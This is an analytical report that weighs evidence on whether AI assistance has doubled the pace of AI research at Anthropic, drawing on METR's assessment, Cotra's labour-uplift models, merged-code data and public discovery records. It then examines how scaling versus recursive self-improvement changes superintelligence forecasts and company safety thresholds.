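Anthropic could also have sped up for a reason largely unrelated to AI's help. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active after METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company. The slope of the industry's trend roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the increase came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's slope did not change. Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025, and its models took the lead.

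OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, so the industry did not double its pace twice. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration, a year later, may reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

This might also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone. Todd found a similar effect in revenue earlier in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the industry's growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew.

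METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025, but it claims that AI explains most of the remaining acceleration. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If growth in that share had been the only cause, we might have expected Anthropic's pace to drop by autumn 2026, but it did not.

On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI kept up its faster pace of progress after 2024, so the effect of a new training method does not necessarily fade within a year. OpenAI's researchers now also use coding agents heavily. If coding agents nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's progress should accelerate a second time, unless Anthropic's internal models are much more useful for research. Until that second acceleration appears, METR's 80 percent figure is hard to accept on the public evidence alone.

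Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. However, hiring can explain an acceleration only if staff numbers began to grow faster. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, no faster than the 2.4-fold growth Tadepalli estimated for leading companies. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

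### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the things that raise capability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the speedup this would require.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Let G be the overall pace compared with the old one, and let s be the share of past growth that came from algorithms, measured in logarithms. Then

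algorithmic speed-up = (G − (1 − s)) / s

With G at 2, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast as before if their share was a half, and 2.5 times as fast if it was two-thirds. Cotra gives about the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. METR's 80 percent figure supports the lower end. If algorithms improved 3 times as fast, and a fifth of the extra pace came from something other than AI or training compute, they would have improved at 1.4 times the old pace without AI. AI then multiplied that pace by 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1.

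This step assumes that a point of AECI takes as much effective compute as it used to. If new training methods have reduced the effective compute needed per point, algorithmic progress in the usual sense may not have sped up so much.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a). If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before,

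labour uplift = algorithmic speed-up^(1/a)

If labour and experiments are equally important, a is 0.5 and the required labour uplift is the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times. The table tests this assumption against the range METR considered plausible. Its figures assume that algorithms supplied half of past growth and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

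| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour uplift if a is 2/3 | Labour uplift if a is 1/2 | Labour uplift if a is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The inferred uplift ranges from 2 to 125, so its size can't be established this way, but it must be larger than the overall speed-up in every case.

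The formula also fixes how easily labour can replace experiments. If replacement is as easy as in Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate (σ = 2.58), tripling algorithmic progress takes about 5.7 times the labour instead of 9. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, no amount of extra labour can more than double algorithmic progress. A threefold speed-up from labour would then be impossible, which is why Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He adds that experiments could still become a bottleneck a little later, which he has always found more plausible.

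Cotra's last adjustment accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, but the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, and research gets harder in proportion to efficiency. After six months at twice the old pace, researchers are half a year ahead of schedule, and the work is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as hard as it would have been. If a = 0.5, they need (√3)² = 3 times the labour to compensate, so the uplift required to maintain that pace rises from 4 to 12. After six months at three times the old pace, they are a full year ahead, and the required uplift rises from 9 to 81.

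Cotra estimates about 10, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. That estimate fits the lower half of the 2-to-3 range well. An 81-fold uplift is hard to believe, so if the pace of algorithmic progress really has been tripled for six months, one of the other assumptions is probably wrong.

A tenfold uplift here means each researcher does everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in each other's way. To check the estimate, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold uplift.

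### Code, surveys and speed tests

That agreement would be more convincing if self-reports were reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff put their uplift at about fourfold. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

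A controlled experiment would be better, but it has become hard to run, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower. When METR began a larger trial that August, more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the people AI helps least, so the results would understate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

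Anthropic's records of its own code avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

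Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, under every standard economic model he tried. For example, in the kind of formula Cotra uses, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8 = 2.8. Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

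That assumption is doubtful. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make these fixes, which are useful but don't bring the next model forward by four years.

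Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is good evidence that AI has become much better at a narrow part of research. But the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up.

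Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent.

### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI is speeding up research this much, we might expect more discoveries outside the companies as well. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked in public records for changes of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

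The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those 39. Microsoft was on course to disclose about 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025. Growth was slower among more severe flaws. In one database, newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in half a year, while those that attackers were known to have used rose only 10 percent.

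Mathematics probably sped up too. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint site rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, although more papers need not mean more important results. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. METR called this weak evidence. The evidence became stronger in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind Lean, a computer proof checker, certified the proof.

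METR found no clear acceleration in software optimisation, the work closest to what an AI company does when it improves its algorithms. It followed seven long-running efforts, including a competition to train a small language model, nanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small part of the reduction. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up.

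This result is some evidence against the view that algorithms at Anthropic now improve two or three times as fast. The difference may arise because nanoGPT competitors have already found most of the easy improvements, while Anthropic's test starts with code that still has many. But experts have also spent years working on the training code for leading models, so it may be more like nanoGPT in that respect.

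METR suggests other explanations. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for better algorithms. Companies also have good reason to keep algorithmic discoveries secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help develop leading language models. Progress could therefore have accelerated inside the companies while the public record stayed flat. The record ends in August, so any more recent change would not appear in it.

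### Which scenarios fit

Several close observers had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while Anthropic's own estimate, made about six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5 times. Davidson also concluded that AI's contribution to research had grown faster than he had realised.

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked forecasters about a two-year period before 2029 in which progress that previously took a year would take only four months. Anthropic's pace is still slower than that, implying about six months, and so far covers only one year at one company.

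Scenario 1, scaling without noticeable help from AI, fits the record badly. Even if METR's 80 percent is much too high, Anthropic's engineers work very differently from how they did in 2024. In Scenario 4, AI's help makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and the curve continues much as before. That doesn't fit well yet either, because Anthropic's curve has steepened and METR found no strong sign of diminishing returns. A slowdown could still come, for instance from the cost of running agents. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that spending by its heaviest users doubled in five weeks to $7,500 a day at list prices, a rate of growth that could not continue for long.

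That leaves Scenarios 2 and 3. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers fits Scenario 2, in which AI is one of several inputs and progress accelerates modestly. Anthropic's own figures look more like the beginning of Scenario 3, but a doubling is small compared with the dramatic change that scenario describes. The doubling also doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate would require about 15 percent more research productivity for every ECI point. The record best fits a possibility that the six scenarios leave out, a gradual acceleration in which AI does a growing share of the research.

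New scores could soon make that judgement out of date. If the pace doubled again, AECI would rise by about 58 points a year instead of 29. Six months of results would be enough to distinguish the two rates if AECI scores vary as little around their trend as the public ECI scores do, and if Anthropic publishes the scores of its unreleased models.

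## Whether the distinction changes forecasts

The original description of the six scenarios expresses doubt that it matters how AI reaches superintelligence. That doubt is justified for forecasts made by extending a curve. If two routes have produced the same curve and will continue to, extending it gives the same date for both, and the forecaster doesn't need to know whether chips, people or AI did the work.

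Two routes to superintelligence can fit the same past data and still imply different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed-up mainly to reinforcement learning and therefore predicts a slower pace by 2027. Someone who attributed the same speed-up to AI's help with research would predict a faster pace.

### One target and three dates

Suppose AI would take eight years to reach some target at the old pace, and the pace has just doubled, as METR thinks Anthropic's has. If it stays doubled, AI gets there in four years. If it keeps doubling every year, the progress made after t years, counted in years at the old pace, is

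2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

This reaches eight years of progress after about 1.9 years. If the boost wears off after a year, AI makes two years of progress in that year and the other six at the old pace, so it takes seven years altogether.

| Distance to the target at the old pace | Pace drops back after a year | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |
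| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 9 months |
| 8 years | 7 years | 4 years | 1.9 years |
| 30 years | 29 years | 15 years | 3.5 years |

Whether progress comes from scaling or recursive self-improvement hardly matters for forecasts of near-term milestones. In the AI Futures Project's November update, a method that extends the recent pace and a model that includes further acceleration both predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on how much research its AI does, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports a more cautious forecast from May, in which Jack Clark put the chance that AI will be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the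 end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. These forecasts all concern when AI takes over research, and the time from then to superintelligence depends much more on the route.

The route also changes what a forecaster needs to be sure about. Moving the target from 8 to 30 years away adds 11 years to the wait if the pace stays doubled, but only 1.6 years if the pace doubles every year. People who expect Scenario 3 can therefore be very unsure how far away superintelligence is and still be fairly confident that it will come soon. Their forecast depends instead on how quickly the pace accelerates. AI would reach the eight-year target in 1.4 years if the pace doubled every six months, and in 2.5 years if it doubled every two years.

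Someone who thinks all three futures are equally likely has a median forecast of four years. The median doesn't show that they also see a one-in-three chance that AI arrives in less than two years and the same chance that it takes seven. Giving all three dates would be more useful.

Waiting to see whether progress is steady or accelerating uses up much of the time available. After six months, the two paths differ by only about 0.2 years of progress at the old pace, or 3 points on Anthropic's capability index. After a year, the gap is about 13 points, which would be hard to miss, but on the accelerating path AI would then be only 11 months from the target.

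### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

In November 2026, Cotra made the most dramatic forecast based on METR's assessment. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra starts from the estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. Better models should speed them up further, which would bring the next models sooner, and so on. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect growing speed-ups by default, and that a naive reading of the assessment points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

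In the eight-year example, reaching the target within a year would require the pace to double about every three and a half months, ending the year at roughly 20 times the old pace. Anthropic's pace has so far doubled once, over about a year. If it kept doubling yearly, AI would make 2.9 years of progress at the old pace in the next twelve months, so Cotra's extrapolation would hold only if superintelligence were already within 2.9 years at that pace.

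Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and warns that the tenfold speed-up it relies on is very uncertain. Cotra had also not seen the unredacted version of METR's report.

Diminishing returns could slow the compounding a lot. Suppose, as before, that algorithms used to improve threefold a year, that research gets harder in proportion, and that labour and experiments matter equally. The table shows how much faster AI would have to make researchers by the end of a year in which the chip supply grows only at its old rate. In both cases, algorithms start the year improving at twice the old pace, which requires AI to make researchers four times as fast.

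| Pace of algorithmic progress at the end of the year | Labour uplift if research gets no harder | Labour uplift if research gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Still twice the old pace | 4 | 36 |
| Four times the old pace | 16 | About 1,000 |

With diminishing returns, and if labour accounts for half of research effort, the uplift has to grow ninefold in a year to keep algorithmic progress at its current pace. Anthropic's research staff put their uplift at about fourfold in March and, in informal polls, at about twelvefold in October. If it kept growing at that rate, it would rise between six- and sevenfold in a year, and progress would gradually slow. But if labour accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the same growth would speed progress up, because a 5.2-fold increase is enough to hold the pace.

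The polls can't settle this. Brinsa reports that staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the results as very loose evidence. METR did not find strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which counts against the most pessimistic figures in the table. Even so, AI could help researchers more every month without bringing superintelligence within a year, because the work could be getting harder just as quickly.

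### Comparing the scenarios in pairs

The route matters least between Scenarios 1 and 2 and most between Scenarios 3 and 4.

| What to forecast | Scenarios 1 and 2 | Scenarios 2 and 3 | Scenarios 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | The same while the curve holds | Earlier in 3, perhaps by years | Earlier in 3, perhaps by many years |
| Takeoff duration | The same while the curve holds | Shorter in 3 once the curve bends | Much shorter in 3 |
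| Main uncertainty | Chips and money in 1; AI's help as well in 2 | In 3, the date and size of the bend | In 4, the length of any flat stretch |
| Warning time | Similar | Shorter in 3 | Longer in 4, though a flat stretch could be falsely reassuring |
| Effect of a limit on computing power | Nearly stops 1, slows 2 | Slows 2; may slow 3 much less | 4 may already be making up for one |

Scenarios 1 and 2 lead to different forecasts once computing power runs short. Suppose computing power and algorithms each supplied half of the old pace of progress, which has since doubled. The extra progress could come entirely from chips or entirely from AI's work on algorithms. Either way, a target that was eight years away at the old pace is now four years away. If the supply of chips then stops growing, progress in the first case falls to half the old pace, and the target is 16 years away. In the second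 case, progress continues at 1.5 times the old pace and reaches the target in 5.3 years. Both figures are best cases, since better algorithms may depend on more chips. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speedup at Anthropic, so the company is probably closer to the second case.

Limiting chips would be a much less reliable way to slow AI progress in Scenario 3, but how much less depends on whether AI researchers can make progress without larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates point in opposite directions on this, so a government can't assume either that restricting chips would stop an acceleration already under way or that it would fail.

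Forecast arrival dates can depend more on how people define the milestone than on whether they expect scaling or recursive self-improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Two people who agree about the route could still give dates 69 years apart if they are forecasting different milestones.

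Sarma and colleagues also think forecasts should show how decisions affect outcomes. If officials know only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening, they can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance. To work that out, a forecaster has to know what is causing the trend.

### Company thresholds that depend on the cause

Some AI companies have already built this distinction into their safety rules. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires both that the pace has doubled and that the doubling is plausibly linked to automation.

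Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold a year to meet this definition. Making researchers twice as productive is not enough. Anthropic compares its pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

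A doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A doubling that came entirely from hiring or more chips would not count, so the same curve may or may not meet the threshold, depending on its cause.

Anthropic made the July revision partly to address what is in effect Scenario 4, in which the overall pace is level or falling but would be far lower without AI. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown elsewhere might continue to cancel out AI's help. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it leaves a gap. Suppose computing power grows only twofold a year, but AI makes algorithms six times better, so effective compute still grows twelvefold and the pace seems unchanged. If the chip supply then recovers and computing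 power grows fourfold, effective compute grows 24-fold and the pace rises by 28 percent, even if AI's contribution stays the same.

Anthropic says that if the threshold is crossed, it will pursue ambitious research into security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and examine its models systematically for dangerous behaviour. It also recommends that any developer at this stage be able to make a strong case that even its own staff could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet all of its recommendations for the industry if competitors don't.

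There is disagreement over whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR reviewed the company's February risk report and objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence about the model. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July.

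In its review of the August report, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

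Cotra's reading seems better for an early warning. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. METR's estimate is also so uncertain that it could be many months before it is clearly above 2. If the acceleration is compounding, the warning would be most useful during those months.

OpenAI sets its highest threshold much higher. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables the company to make a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's present pace would fall far short of this. A model reaches OpenAI's lower "high" level if its help is comparable to giving every researcher a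 capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That level therefore depends on how much AI contributes, not on whether progress has accelerated.

### What forecasters expected

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far evidence about automation shifts forecasts. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, how likely effective compute was to grow at three times its 2018–2023 pace for two years before 2029.

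| What the forecasters assumed | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5 percent | 18 percent |

This assumption more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate and closed most of the gap, but it barely changed the experts' estimate. A stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, led the experts to think a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, partly because many expected this to happen by 2027 anyway.

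Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly. They expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's initial training. In this report's terms, they thought better methods were more likely than scaling to cause a sharp change.

Their estimates now look low. METR puts progress across all developers since October 2025 at 1.4 times the earlier pace, and the pace of benchmark progress had already nearly doubled in April 2024. Together, these changes put the industry at about 2.7 times its pace before 2024. This doesn't settle the question, because benchmark scores are not the same as effective compute and the faster pace would have to last for two years. But a threefold acceleration now seems less remote than it did to most of the forecasters.

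The experts and superforecasters agreed about the acceleration but disagreed about its consequences. METR also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the damage.

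The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The result still suggests that better evidence about the route to superintelligence would improve forecasts of AI capability more than forecasts of its effects on the world.

### Measurements that would tell the scenarios apart

A capability curve shows a bend only after it has happened. Four other measurements could show sooner which scenario is under way.

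| Measurement | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback gain: how much each improvement in AI speeds up research | Close to zero | Clear, but too small to sustain acceleration | Large enough to sustain it | Perhaps large, but research gets harder at least as fast |
| Length of the development cycle | AI has little effect on it | Fairly steady | Getting shorter | Steady or getting longer |
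| Computing power's share of growth | Nearly all | Substantial | Falling while total growth rises | Falling while total growth stays level or drops |
| AI's share of technical advances | Very small | Growing gradually | Nearly all by the time of the bend | Nearly all once RSI takes over |

AI's share of technical advances would quickly rule out Scenario 1 but couldn't distinguish Scenario 3 from Scenario 4, since AI does most of the research in both. The feedback gain is the best measure for telling those two apart, if companies also report how quickly research is getting harder. A gain of 15 percent per ECI point, which Cunningham and colleagues think would sustain acceleration today, might not be enough in two years.

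Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps in the evidence are how fast algorithms improve inside AI companies, how the companies divide research spending, and how much AI contributes directly. They want spending broken down into people, data, experiments and running AI for research. If a company ran many more agents but didn't enlarge its experiments, and its algorithms still improved faster, the shortage of chips for experiments would look less serious.

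Release dates are a poor measure of the development cycle, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR instead used the date when most employees gained access to each model. Shorter gaps between those dates could mean that AI is helping to produce its successors faster, but a company could also shorten the gaps by making smaller improvements more often.

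Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that officials should reconsider forecasts of distant AGI if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or if it can complete several-week software projects without help. The first is a sensible reason to expect AGI sooner but weak evidence for Scenario 3, because the research that people still do would limit the speed-up.

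Companies have the best data but may not want to publish it while their rivals keep theirs private. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend common formats for recording the data, so companies could share it if they later needed to coordinate. They also warn that yearly assessments may be too slow. In the example where the pace doubles every year, officials would receive only one assessment before AI reached the target.
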